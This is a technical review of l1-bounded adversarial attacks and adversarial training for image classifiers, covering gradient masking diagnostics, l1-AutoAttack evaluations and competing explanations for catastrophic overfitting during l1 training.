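The l1-Square Attack uses no gradients, only the scores that the model gives to each class, and it makes up to 5,000 queries per image. In each iteration, it picks two square windows of the image at random. It erases the perturbation in one window and moves the freed budget, together with any unused budget, into the other with random signs. It then triples the perturbation and applies the exact projection, which removes the smallest changes and so makes the perturbation sparser. The attack keeps the new image only if it narrows the gap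 between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The windows shrink as the search continues.

This crude search does worse than l1-APGD on most models, but it is useful because a bad gradient cannot send it in the wrong direction. Tramèr and Boneh found such a gradient in a network they trained on handwritten digits against l-infinity attacks of size 0.3. Its first layer learned to output zero for any pixel value below a threshold of about that size. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero. An l1 attack may cross the threshold by turning a black pixel white, but the derivative at a black pixel is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot detect that a large change would have any effect. A model of this kind trained by Maini and colleagues kept 61.8% accuracy under their l1 gradient attack and 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack, which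 needs only the predicted class.

### A masked model among ordinary ones

Croce and Hein tested 12 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 12, on 1,000 images each. One was a 2020 defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng that keeps only the strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output can jump when the input changes slightly. Another was a 2020 model by Kim, Tack and Hwang, which Croce and Hein had to retrain. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent for these two models and three others. SLIDE, FAB and l1-APGD each ran once for 100 iterations, and the last column shows accuracy under the full l1-AutoAttack.

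| Model | Clean | SLIDE | FAB | l1-APGD | Square | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with l1-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained against l2 attacks | 91.5 | 35.1 | 39.9 | 30.2 | 52.7 | 26.9 |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | 88.7 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, retrained | 81.9 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 18.9 | 36.0 | 15.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.4 | 33.3 | 78.9 | 41.4 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

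On the model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB leaves 78.9% accuracy, almost the same as on clean inputs, while Square leaves 20.2%. Someone who tested the model with FAB alone would have concluded that l1 attacks barely affect it. Square also leaves 21 points less accuracy than l1-APGD on this model, whereas it leaves between 8 and 23 points more on the other 11.

The gradient attacks also gave widely different results on this model. Croce and Hein ran six of them on every model, and on this one the accuracy under attack ranged from 33.3% to 78.9%. On each of the other models, the best and worst attacks differed by at most about 18 points. This was also the only model on which any attack did better than l1-APGD in a single run. Masking does not stop all gradient attacks equally, and SLIDE with ten restarts lowered the accuracy to 22.5%, close to Square's result.

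### The signs of masking, and what they miss

Testers commonly look for a few symptoms of gradient masking, though all of them can mislead. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, repeats three that Athalye and colleagues had described: gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones, accuracy stays high as the perturbation budget grows, and even an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. Testers also suspect masking when extra attack steps or restarts help a great deal, because good gradients should lead to an adversarial example from almost any starting point.

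Comparing a gradient-based attack with a gradient-free one reveals severe masking but can miss milder cases. A CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained against their l1 attack kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack and 8.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, a gap too large to miss. However, Square, another gradient-free attack, is normally 8 to 23 points weaker than l1-APGD. If masking weakened l1-APGD by only ten points, Square would usually still be the weaker attack, and the comparison would not reveal the masking.

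The gradient-free attack must also be strong. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, a different gradient-free l1 attack, ZO-ADMM, left 78.5% accuracy after the same 5,000 queries. l1-APGD left 41.4%, so a tester who relied on ZO-ADMM would have seen no sign of masking in a model that masks heavily. Gomes's l-infinity experiments show the same problem. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, kept 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy under PGD. They kept almost the same accuracy, 73.0% and 67.0%, under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from random samples. AutoAttack, the l-infinity counterpart of l1-AutoAttack, reduced both to 39%.

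For l1, the comparison can also suggest masking where there is none. If SLIDE changes a tenth of the values per step, Square beats it on eight of the 11 models that show no other sign of masking. The l-infinity-trained model would look strongly masked, with 59.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 28.0% under Square. But l1-APGD reduces the same model's accuracy to 8.0%, so its gradients are usable and SLIDE did poorly because of the chosen sparsity. A better result from the gradient-free attack is therefore evidence of masking only if the gradient attack was properly set up.

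Square is more useful for finding images that it breaks and l1-APGD does not. The published figures allow a rough version of this check. Adding FAB and Square to the two l1-APGD attacks lowered the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues from 27.2% to 16.9%. It lowered the accuracy of each of the other 11 models by at most 0.3 points, or three images in a thousand. Even a modest number of images that only Square can break is suspicious, so this check does not require Square to be the stronger attack overall.

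The effect of restarts also needs a baseline. Maini and colleagues found that ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on all their models, so a drop of that size doesn't show that a model masks its gradients. The masked model stands out more clearly with l1-APGD, where going from one run to five lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points on 11 of Croce and Hein's models and by 9.2 points on the masked one.

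But restarts do not help if the gradients are useless at every starting point, and this is worse for the tester because the unchanged result looks like convergence. When Croce and Hein gave FAB nine restarts on the masked model, robust accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.6%. With ALMA, another attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, it was 74.5% after 100 iterations and 75.0% after 1,000. Both attacks overestimated robust accuracy by nearly 60 points.

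Raising the budget would have exposed ALMA's failure. On the masked model, accuracy under ALMA hardly changed when the budget rose from 8 (75.3%) to 12 (75.0%). On the l2-trained model, the same increase lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 34.7%. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more, so a nearly flat curve at these budgets is a good reason to distrust the attack.

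The extreme version of this test removes the limit on perturbation size. An attacker with an l1 budget of 1,536 can turn any CIFAR-10 image uniform grey, leaving nothing to classify, so an attack that still fails must be following very poor gradients. Few masked models have gradients that poor. In Gomes's tests, Adversarial Interpolation failed because it kept 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, but Feature Scatter fell to 0% and passed. A network that had gone through catastrophic overfitting also passed, although its accuracy at the ordinary budget was 73% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

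Gomes's main objection to these symptoms is that they are either present or absent, while masking is a matter of degree. One alternative is to plot the loss along the direction of the gradient. On a network that is robust without masking, the loss rises slowly. On the masked networks that Gomes examined, it rose sharply very close to the image and then dropped again, so an attack that took one long step in that direction landed where the loss was low. The plot gives some idea of why an attack fails, but it shows only one direction, and an l1 attack moves along a few coordinates that may have little to do with the gradient as a whole.

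### When the original test was simply weak

Kim and colleagues reported an l1 robust accuracy of 81.18%, but l1-AutoAttack reduced it to 15.1%. A weak attack in the original evaluation is a more likely explanation for this gap than gradient masking. All six gradient attacks lowered the model's accuracy more than Square did, and a single run of l1-APGD reduced it to 18.9%, so the model's gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples.

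Kim and colleagues could not share the original model for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained and tested new models using the official code. For two variants, they reproduced both the clean accuracy and the l-infinity robust accuracy. For a third, they matched only the robust accuracy. The table shows this third variant because it was the most robust of the three against l1 attacks. A difference between the copy and the original could account for part of the 66-point gap, but probably not most of it, since the other two variants did even worse under l1.

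A second model in the same comparison, by Xu and Yang, showed the same pattern. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 59.63% to 7.6%, with l1-APGD leaving 10.9% and Square 32.0%. Croce and Hein tested this model as its designers had released it. A large drop under a better attack therefore shows that the earlier figure was wrong, but calling it masking also requires evidence that competent gradient attacks perform poorly.

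### Does l1-AutoAttack still hold up?

When Croce and Hein published l1-AutoAttack in 2021, it already slightly overestimated the robustness of the model they had trained with l1-APGD. Five other attacks combined reduced the model's robust accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. They suspected that the model had slightly overfitted to l1-APGD, which makes up half of l1-AutoAttack. Robust accuracy measured mainly with the training attack, or a similar one, therefore deserves some extra scepticism.

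The best recent check comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They compared l1-AutoAttack with sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, using 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. At the usual budgets (12 and 40), their largest set matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on 20 of the 30. The mean improvement was 0.6 points on the 13 models not used to choose the attacks. The largest improvement on any model was 2.5 points, and where l1-AutoAttack did better, the difference was less than one point. Their set used 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, while l1-AutoAttack never averaged more than about 5,200. For the one model trained only against l1 attacks, the estimated robust accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.7%.

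These are small corrections for a five-year-old test. The winning set still uses three quarters of its computation on a version of APGD that Scionis and colleagues adapted to look for minimal perturbations, with the same sparse signed step and exact projection as l1-APGD. They mostly improved the search around it, by adding restarts and two other gradient attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) independently supports combining attacks. It compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and none found the smallest known perturbation consistently enough to reach the maximum score.

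Comparing the new attack sets with l1-AutoAttack is much less reassuring for a model that might mask its gradients. Every attack in the new sets uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues state that the sets do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. Agreement with l1-AutoAttack therefore shows only that the gradient attacks have done about as well as gradient attacks can. Square is the only attack in either test that would reveal whether all the gradient attacks were failing together, and with 5,000 queries it is a fairly weak check. L1 models also get less outside scrutiny than models for other norms, because RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, covers l2 and l-infinity but not l1.

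There is also direct evidence that l1-APGD misses adversarial examples that the l1 budget allows. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed but also limited how far any single value could move. The extra limit shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so it cannot increase the true number of vulnerable images. Yet l1-APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3% on an ImageNet model with a limit of 4/255, and from 97.4% to 98.3% on a CIFAR-100 model.

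Both models were undefended and the budgets were lower than usual (20 and 4), so the result is weak evidence of how far l1-AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of trained defences. The result may be related to how sparse the attack's perturbations tend to be. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that on most models l1-APGD changed more values than a Frank–Wolfe attack for a norm very close to l1, so different algorithms do tend to search different parts of nearly the same threat model.

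The experiment by Shirian and colleagues also suggests a check that needs no new attack. A tester can rerun l1-APGD with a limit on each value and count the images that only the restricted run breaks. Each such image proves that the unrestricted search failed there, because of either masked gradients or an unlucky path. Finding no such images is inconclusive, since both runs follow the same gradients.

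## How can training with a ten-step attack end in masked gradients?

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed that training with a one-step attack can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the model robust. This can also happen with ten steps, because all ten gradients that the attack follows depend on the model's weights. The loss is low if those gradients lead to a harmless perturbation, even when harmful ones exist. More steps should make this less likely, since each new gradient can redirect the attack, but the attack still computes gradients at only ten points per image.

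A masked model can do better than a robust one under a multi-step attack. The digit network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against l-infinity attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under 100 steps of l2-bounded PGD, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. A second network, which they trained directly against l2-bounded PGD, kept 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh describe this robust network as a sub-optimal local minimum of its own training procedure. The objective therefore did not rule out masking, and training just happened to reach a robust network. With l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, training often produced a masked network instead.

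### Failures with 50 steps

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against l1 attacks alone, with 50 steps per attack. The model kept 69.1% accuracy under 100 steps of its training attack but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. It classified 73.3% of clean images correctly, so the results of the gradient attack suggested that perturbations within the l1 budget of 12 could lower its accuracy by only about four points. When Maini and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model withstood all three of their l1 attacks, its accuracy was 7.9%.

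A very simple attack was enough to break the l1-trained model. Salt-and-pepper noise, one of the three attacks, only turns random pixels black or white, yet it reduced the model's accuracy to 35.5%. The gradient attack left this model with 34 points more accuracy than the noise did, whereas it left each of the other five CIFAR-10 models in the same comparison with at least 20 points less.

The model was also the least robust of the six to l1 attacks, the only kind it had trained on. A model trained against l2 attacks kept 46.6% accuracy under the same three l1 attacks, and even one trained against l-infinity attacks kept 16.0%.

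Croce and Hein later cited this result as a case of severe gradient obfuscation. In the original paper, Maini and colleagues wrote only that robustness to the training attack did not seem to carry over to other attacks. The stronger description is probably right, because random noise should not beat a gradient attack with 100 steps and ten restarts if the gradients were useful.

The same training method worked on handwritten digits. At a budget of 10, the l1-trained digit model of Maini and colleagues kept 74.6% accuracy under the gradient attack, 89.1% under the Pointwise Attack, and 70.0% under all three l1 attacks together. Training against l1 attacks therefore does not always fail, and the data or the network must matter too.

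A second failure on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network, a ResNet-20, at the same budget, using 50 attack steps and training batches that were half clean images. The model kept 70.3% accuracy under l1-bounded PGD. The Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original, reduced this to 22.4%. That is a loss of over two thirds of the measured accuracy, which Croce and Hein summarised as more than halving it.

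Some of this gap exists because the PGD attack is weak. On an undefended network, it left 31.7% accuracy and the Brendel & Bethge attack left 0.0%, so PGD missed many adversarial examples even without adversarial training. This weakness does not explain the whole gap, because accuracy under the two attacks differed by 48 points on the l1-trained network but by less than six points on networks trained against l2 or l-infinity attacks. Training against this particular PGD attack probably made the network better at resisting it, in addition to whatever real robustness the network gained.

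The Brendel & Bethge attack also uses gradients, so the network's gradients were good enough to guide an attack that started from a different point and moved differently. The masking, if that is the right word, was therefore partial. As in Maini and colleagues' experiments, the l2-trained network was more robust to l1 attacks (34.2%) than the l1-trained one (22.3%).

### A warning in a footnote

Tramèr and Boneh had run into the problem a year earlier, while training with their new attack, SLIDE. They report in a footnote, without giving figures, that when SLIDE changed the same share of input values in every attack, the model overfitted and failed to achieve "general robustness".

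To fix it, they drew the share of values at random from between 0.5% and 20% for each attack during training, which on a CIFAR-10 image means 15 to 614 values per step. They also raised the number of steps from 10 to 20, because 10 had not produced a strong enough attack.

The resulting model looks sound. It correctly classified 90.8% of clean images and 66.6% under SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy was also 66.6% under EAD, a slower attack that uses a different optimisation method, and 84.7% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Under all three attacks combined, it was 66.2%. The matching SLIDE and EAD results are reassuring, because a model that had learned to defeat SLIDE in particular should have done worse under EAD. However, the budget was about 7.8 instead of 12, and stronger tests such as l1-APGD did not exist in 2019.

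Tramèr and Boneh made both changes together, so their result does not establish which one helped. Maini and colleagues trained their model against an attack that took 50 steps and randomly varied the number of values changed in each step, but only between 5 and 20, so every step was very sparse. Randomness and many steps were not enough there, so the much wider range of sparsities in Tramèr and Boneh's training may have made the difference. This remains a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their budgets and networks.

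### The collapse around iteration 4,000

The figures so far describe only finished models, so they do not show whether the models were ever robust or when they lost that robustness. Croce and Hein answered both questions in 2021 by tracking accuracy throughout training.

A classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 at an l1 budget of 12, using ten-step SLIDE with its default sparsity of $k=0.01$, which changes 31 values per step. Over 30 epochs, its accuracy was measured on both training and test images under two attacks, the same ten-step SLIDE and l1-APGD with 100 iterations.

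At first, the model was robust to both l1-APGD and SLIDE. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped to nearly 0% on both training and test images, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. If the batches contained 128 images, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the drop came after about ten epochs, a third of the way through training.

Before the collapse, the procedure works as intended. SLIDE's ten steps can change at most 310 of the 3,072 values. The resulting perturbation is harmful enough to be a useful substitute for the worst one, though it is weaker. Adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input also improves accuracy under l1-APGD.

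After the collapse, SLIDE still follows ten gradients and returns a permitted perturbation, but the model now classifies most of the perturbed images correctly. The loss on these images is low, and the weight update depends only on that loss, so it contains no direct information about the harmful perturbations that SLIDE misses. l1-APGD finds such perturbations for almost every image, using the same model and the same budget.

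The problem shows up only when the model is tested with a different attack. The adversarial loss stays low during training. Testing on held-out images is the standard way to catch overfitting, but SLIDE fails on those images too, so the accuracy looks just as good.

Croce and Hein call this catastrophic overfitting too, but it differs from the collapse in FGSM training. An attack with several short steps still breaks a model that has collapsed in FGSM training, whereas this model withstands SLIDE's ten steps.

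l1-APGD also follows gradients, and it succeeds on nearly all images, so the collapsed model masks its gradients from SLIDE in particular. l1-APGD ran for ten times as many iterations as SLIDE, and it also starts with far less sparse steps and adapts them as it runs. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences, so it does not show whether SLIDE would have broken the model with 100 steps. Maini and colleagues tested their model with twice as many steps as they had used in training, and the attack still left it with 69.1% accuracy, which suggests that extra steps may not be enough.

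### Ten steps without a collapse

Croce and Hein prevented the collapse by raising only the share of values that SLIDE changes in each step, from 1% (31 values) to 5% (about 154). They kept the number of steps at ten. The model's final robust accuracy was around 50%.

Both versions of SLIDE compute ten gradients per image and have the same budget, but one ends with a robust accuracy near zero and the other with about 50%. Something other than the number of steps must therefore explain the difference.

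Croce and Hein consider 50% robustness poor and attribute it to training with a weaker attack. They point out that SLIDE usually does worse when it changes more than 1% of the values, which is true of most of the models they tested but not of the most relevant ones. On their own l1-trained model, SLIDE with 100 iterations was slightly stronger when it changed more values, leaving 64.4% accuracy at 3% and 65.7% at 10%, compared with 66.6% at 1%. Changing 3% also worked best on two models that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms. A ten-step training attack may behave differently from these long test runs, but the results make a weaker training attack a less certain explanation for the lower robustness.

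The 50% figure was also respectable for its time. The best earlier model in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 51.8% accuracy against a set of strong attacks.

The second remedy was to train with l1-APGD, again for ten steps. In training, its first step changes 5% of the values instead of the 20% used in testing. This is about 154 values, the same number as in the less sparse version of SLIDE. l1-APGD then adapts the number as usual, but because the run is so short, it does so after every iteration instead of every fourth. A single training attack can therefore go through several levels of sparsity.

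When Croce and Hein trained with this attack, accuracy did not collapse under either 100 iterations of l1-APGD or SLIDE during the 30 epochs they plotted. Their final model, trained for 100 epochs, correctly classified 87.1% of clean images. They then attacked it with five methods that it had not trained on, including SLIDE with ten restarts, EAD and the Brendel & Bethge attack. The model classified 59.7% of the images correctly under all five attacks. This was almost eight points above the best earlier model, and the highest l1 robustness at this budget that they knew of in 2021.

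Several other results suggest that this robustness is real. The Pointwise Attack left 79.7% accuracy, compared with 8.4% on the masked model of Maini and colleagues. Accuracy also falls steadily as the budget grows, as one would expect without masking. Under l1-AutoAttack, it was 70.6% at a budget of 8 and 60.3% at 12. At a budget of 16, well beyond what the model trained on, a single run of l1-APGD left 50.6%.

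The slight overfitting to l1-APGD that Croce and Hein suspected in this model matters little. The Brendel & Bethge attack reached 59.9% on its own, but the five attacks together succeeded on only six more images per thousand than l1-AutoAttack, and at a budget of 8 the difference disappears.

The comparison between SLIDE and l1-APGD is less controlled than the one between the two versions of SLIDE. The attacks differ in sparsity, step length and projection, so it is unclear which of these prevented the collapse. The final model also used softplus, a smooth activation function that might make gradients more reliable regardless of the training attack, and Croce and Hein do not specify whether the SLIDE runs used it too. They write that l1-APGD "mitigates the risk" of catastrophic overfitting, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. They leave explaining why it works to future research.

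### What the number of steps does and does not buy

The table compares the l1 training runs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. The fifth column shows accuracy under the kind of attack used in training, and the last shows accuracy under the strongest test of each model, which usually combines several attacks.

| Training run | Steps | Values changed per step | Budget | Same kind of attack | Strongest test |
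|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50 | 5 to 20, at random | 12 | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 | not stated | 12 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, SLIDE | 20 | 15 to 614, at random | 7.8 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| Croce and Hein, SLIDE | 10 | 31 | 12 | high | near 0 |
| Croce and Hein, less sparse SLIDE | 10 | about 154 | 12 | not stated | about 50 |
| Croce and Hein, l1-APGD | 10 | about 154 at first, then adaptive | 12 | 60.8 | 59.7 |

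The two runs with the most steps both failed, and two of the three runs with the fewest steps succeeded. Accuracy under the training attack was similarly misleading. Higher accuracy went with failure more often than with success, and other attacks broke the two models that scored highest.

Extra steps can still help. An attack that stops early can miss adversarial examples that a longer one would find, and Tramèr and Boneh found ten steps too few for a strong attack. Croce and Hein used ten steps in every run, so they did not test whether 20 or 50 would have delayed the collapse with the default version of SLIDE. But a large number of steps does not protect a model by itself, because the model can learn to defeat the whole sequence when every step is very sparse.

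The controlled evidence for this is limited, since Croce and Hein plot one training run for each attack and report only the outcome for the less sparse version of SLIDE. In 2021, they knew of no earlier work focused on training models against l1 attacks alone, and in 2023 Jiang, Liu and colleagues were still looking for a stable way to do it.

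## What causes the collapse?

No experiment has settled why l1 training collapses, but the best lead is the number of input values that each attack step changes. In the l1 training runs for which this number was reported, training failed when every step was very sparse and succeeded when at least some steps changed about 150 values or more. Researchers disagree about how sparse steps might cause the collapse, and other proposed causes include a weak attack, a rough loss surface and easily learned features in the images. Only the explanations that involve sparsity and attack strength are based on l1 models that collapsed. The evidence for the others comes from l0, l2 and l-infinity training.

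### Too little variety

Croce and Hein wrote in 2021 that they had "no final explanation" for the collapse of their SLIDE-trained model. Their working hypothesis was that a standard l1 attack produces perturbations of nearly uniform sparsity, so training leaves most of the threat model unexplored. A model could then reach a low training loss by resisting perturbations of that sparsity while remaining vulnerable to all others. l1-APGD would prevent this because it adapts the sparsity of its perturbations to each image.

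SLIDE's step length gives a rough idea of how uniform its perturbations are. If training used the same step length as Croce and Hein's tests, about four steps use up the budget of 12. At the default sparsity, those steps change 31 values if they all change the same ones and 124 if they never overlap, a narrow range in an image with 3,072 values.

The hypothesis fits the success of l1-APGD and Tramèr and Boneh's report that SLIDE worked once they drew its sparsity at random. But training with the less sparse version of SLIDE, which changes 5% of the values per step, did not collapse, even though its sparsity was also fixed. By the same calculation, its perturbations change between 154 and 616 values. The maximum is again four times the minimum, so the perturbations are not much more varied, and a lack of variety should have made this run collapse too.

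Random sparsity did not save the model of Maini and colleagues either, so variety within a narrow, sparse range is apparently not enough.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion directly tested a similar idea about l-infinity training, that random starts help by adding variety, and refuted it. They suggested that random starts help by making perturbations smaller on average, but later work prevented the collapse with larger perturbations, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) recount in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. One training run was enough to refute each idea. The equivalent run for l1 would train with l1-APGD while holding its sparsity at 5% throughout. If the model stayed robust, adaptive sparsity could not be what protects it.

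### Steps that are too sparse

Jiang, Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to sparsity. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, they argue that the model may overfit to the sparse perturbations that coordinate descent favours and become vulnerable to "relatively dense attacks". This hypothesis is more specific than Croce and Hein's because it predicts which kind of attack the model will be vulnerable to.

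Among the known training runs, density separates the failures from the successes well, and more cleanly than variety or the number of steps does. But there are only five runs, and they use different networks and budgets.

There is also some evidence that sparse attacks miss dense perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) cites a finding by Jiang, Liu and colleagues that l1-AutoAttack generates non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE does not find.

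Jiang, Liu and colleagues then removed coordinate descent from training. Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes one step along the full gradient and projects the result back into an l1 ball, and they report no collapse. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, a step with their CIFAR-10 settings would change about 770 values after projection, 25 times as many as a default SLIDE step. But Fast-EG-l1 also changes the step length and doubles the training budget, so its success can't be attributed to changing more values per step alone.

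Coordinate descent cannot be the whole cause, because the less sparse version of SLIDE and l1-APGD both use it. In Jiang, Liu and colleagues' own comparison, training with l1-APGD reached 55.8% robust accuracy, compared with 50.3% for Fast-EG-l1. Choosing the largest gradients seems not to be harmful as long as the attack chooses enough of them.

The model of Maini and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the prediction about dense attacks. Salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack, which other researchers had designed for the l0 norm, are sparse attacks, yet both reduced the model's accuracy far more than the training attack did. On an average image, changing about two dozen values to fully black or white uses up the budget of 12. The training attack moved each chosen value by at most 0.2 per step, so it could easily have produced denser perturbations than these two attacks did.

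Sparse steps may therefore cause the collapse while leaving the model vulnerable to more than dense perturbations. A model that has learned to misdirect a sequence of sparse steps could be vulnerable to almost any perturbation that the sequence no longer reaches, whether dense or concentrated. This is closer to Croce and Hein's explanation, an unexplored threat model, except that the cause would be sparse steps rather than uniform ones.

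One could easily check this on a collapsed model by counting how many values l1-APGD changes in its successful perturbations. If most of these perturbations were as sparse as SLIDE's, the prediction of Jiang, Liu and colleagues would be wrong for that model. Croce and Hein published their collapsed model's accuracy curves, but not these counts.

### A weak attack

A simpler explanation is that the training attack does not find damaging enough perturbations. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who take this view of one-step training, also produced the collapse with a single step of DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest boundary between two classes. The collapse is therefore not specific to FGSM. SLIDE is not a particularly strong attack either.

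The weakness of the attack does not seem to explain the collapse on its own. Raising SLIDE's sparsity setting from 1% to 5% prevented the collapse, even though it made the attack weaker, according to Croce and Hein. The drop in strength is somewhat uncertain, but there is no sign that the attack became strong enough to explain the rise in robust accuracy from near 0% to about 50%.

Training against l0 attacks is a second example. The established method uses 20 attack steps but stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Zhong and colleagues report that the method limits the attack in this way to avoid the collapse. They found that stopping early kept the gradients from becoming too large while the perturbations stayed effective.

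The explanation could still hold under a different definition of weakness. An attack's strength on a finished model is the damage it does there, but what matters in training may be how easily the weights can change to disable it. The less sparse version of SLIDE could do less damage to a finished model and still be harder to disable. But the explanation then nearly reduces to the claim that training disables the attacks that are easy to disable. To be useful, it must identify which design choices make an attack easy to disable, and sparse steps are only one candidate.

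Another possible cause is SLIDE's original projection, which projects onto the l1 ball and then clips. In Croce and Hein's simulation, this method left the most perturbation budget unused when a step changed fewer than about 50 values. Default SLIDE takes steps that sparse, but the less sparse version does not. If both training runs used the original projection, the denser steps may have prevented the collapse partly by letting the attack reach the boundary of the threat model.

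SLIDE's projection is probably a minor cause. The simulation took steps as long as the whole budget, about four times SLIDE's usual step, and exact projection improved SLIDE only slightly in Croce and Hein's tests. One training run with the default sparsity and exact projection would settle the question. If that model also collapsed, SLIDE's projection would not be the cause.

### A rough loss surface

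The explanations so far concern how the attack chooses perturbations. Zhong and colleagues add a problem with the weight updates. They study how abruptly the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the model's weights can change when the weights move slightly. If it changes abruptly, an update that lowers the loss at the current weights may be a poor choice at nearby weights, and training becomes unstable.

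Their argument compares two nearby sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, whose worst perturbations for the same image are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. They assume that the model's outputs, and the gradients of those outputs with respect to the weights, change at a limited rate. Their Theorem 4.4 then bounds the change in the gradient of the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_2)\|\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta$$

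The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$, $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_\theta$ are the assumed limits. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term need not shrink, because a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one, which can make the gradient jump. Weight updates can therefore be unstable in the same way as the l1 attack step.

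The size of the possible jump depends on how far apart two permitted perturbations can be. The table gives the largest such distance on CIFAR-10 for each threat model, calculated from its budget and the box constraint. The l0 budget, 360 of the 3,072 values, is the one Zhong and colleagues use.

| Threat model | Largest distance, l1 norm | Largest distance, l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| l0, 360 values | 720 | 26.8 |
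| l1, budget 12 | 24 | 4.9 |
| l2, budget 0.5 | 55.4 | 1 |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | 192.8 | 3.5 |

The l0 threat model has the largest distance in both columns, which is the comparison Zhong and colleagues care about. The l1 threat model has the smallest distance of the four in the l1 norm, but the second largest in the l2 norm. Zhong and colleagues list an l1 budget of 24 instead of 12, but using 24 doesn't change the order. The theory therefore gives no clear reason to expect more trouble from l1 than from l-infinity.

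It is also only an upper bound on the size of a jump. The term $4L_\theta$ remains even when the two worst perturbations are identical and the gradient therefore cannot jump, so the bound can greatly overestimate the jump. It also does not measure how often jumps occur in training.

Zhong and colleagues estimated the sharpest curvatures of the loss surface for one model per norm, using the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The l0 surface was the most sharply curved, even when the attacker could change only a single pixel. They then plotted the loss while moving the weights slightly in the two most curved directions. The l0 loss varied by tens of units, the l1 loss by roughly 0.8, the l2 by about 0.15 and the l-infinity by about 0.1.

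These plots suggest that the l1 surface is rougher than the l2 and l-infinity ones, which the theory alone could not establish. But each model came from a different training method, and the l1 model was trained at the larger budget of 24. More importantly, that model came from Fast-EG-l1, and Zhong and colleagues state that only the l0 models in this comparison collapsed. A smooth enough surface in an l1 model that did not collapse is weak evidence about the surface that default SLIDE produces just before iteration 4,000.

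Roughness does not fully explain the collapse even for l0. Zhong and colleagues tried two ways of smoothing the loss in one-step training, which otherwise ended with 0.0% robust accuracy. According to their theory, mixing the adversarial loss with the ordinary loss on clean images reduces the possible jumps in the gradient, but alone it reached only 2.6% and the model still collapsed. Soft labels, which replace a single correct class with a spread of probabilities, reached 29.3% in a method that also reweights the training images. According to the same theory, however, soft labels do not reduce these jumps and only limit how fast the loss changes. Combining several such techniques gave up to 63.0%, so smoothing helps, though perhaps not for the reason given in Theorem 4.4.

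### The right size in the wrong place

Zhong and colleagues traced the l0 collapse more directly to the one-step attack, which changes the wrong pixels. In l-infinity training, a collapsed model withstands the full step but often fails when the same step is shortened, so the attack's direction is right but its step is too large. Zhong and colleagues tried shrinking the perturbations on their collapsed l0 models too, in stages, and measured the accuracy at each stage.

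A model trained on changes to 20 pixels correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images with the full one-step perturbation. Shrinking the perturbation to a fifth of its size reduced accuracy to 69.1%, and no other size tested reduced it further. A strong set of l0 attacks reduced it to 0.0%. On models from 20-step training, the pixels changed by the two kinds of attack barely overlapped.

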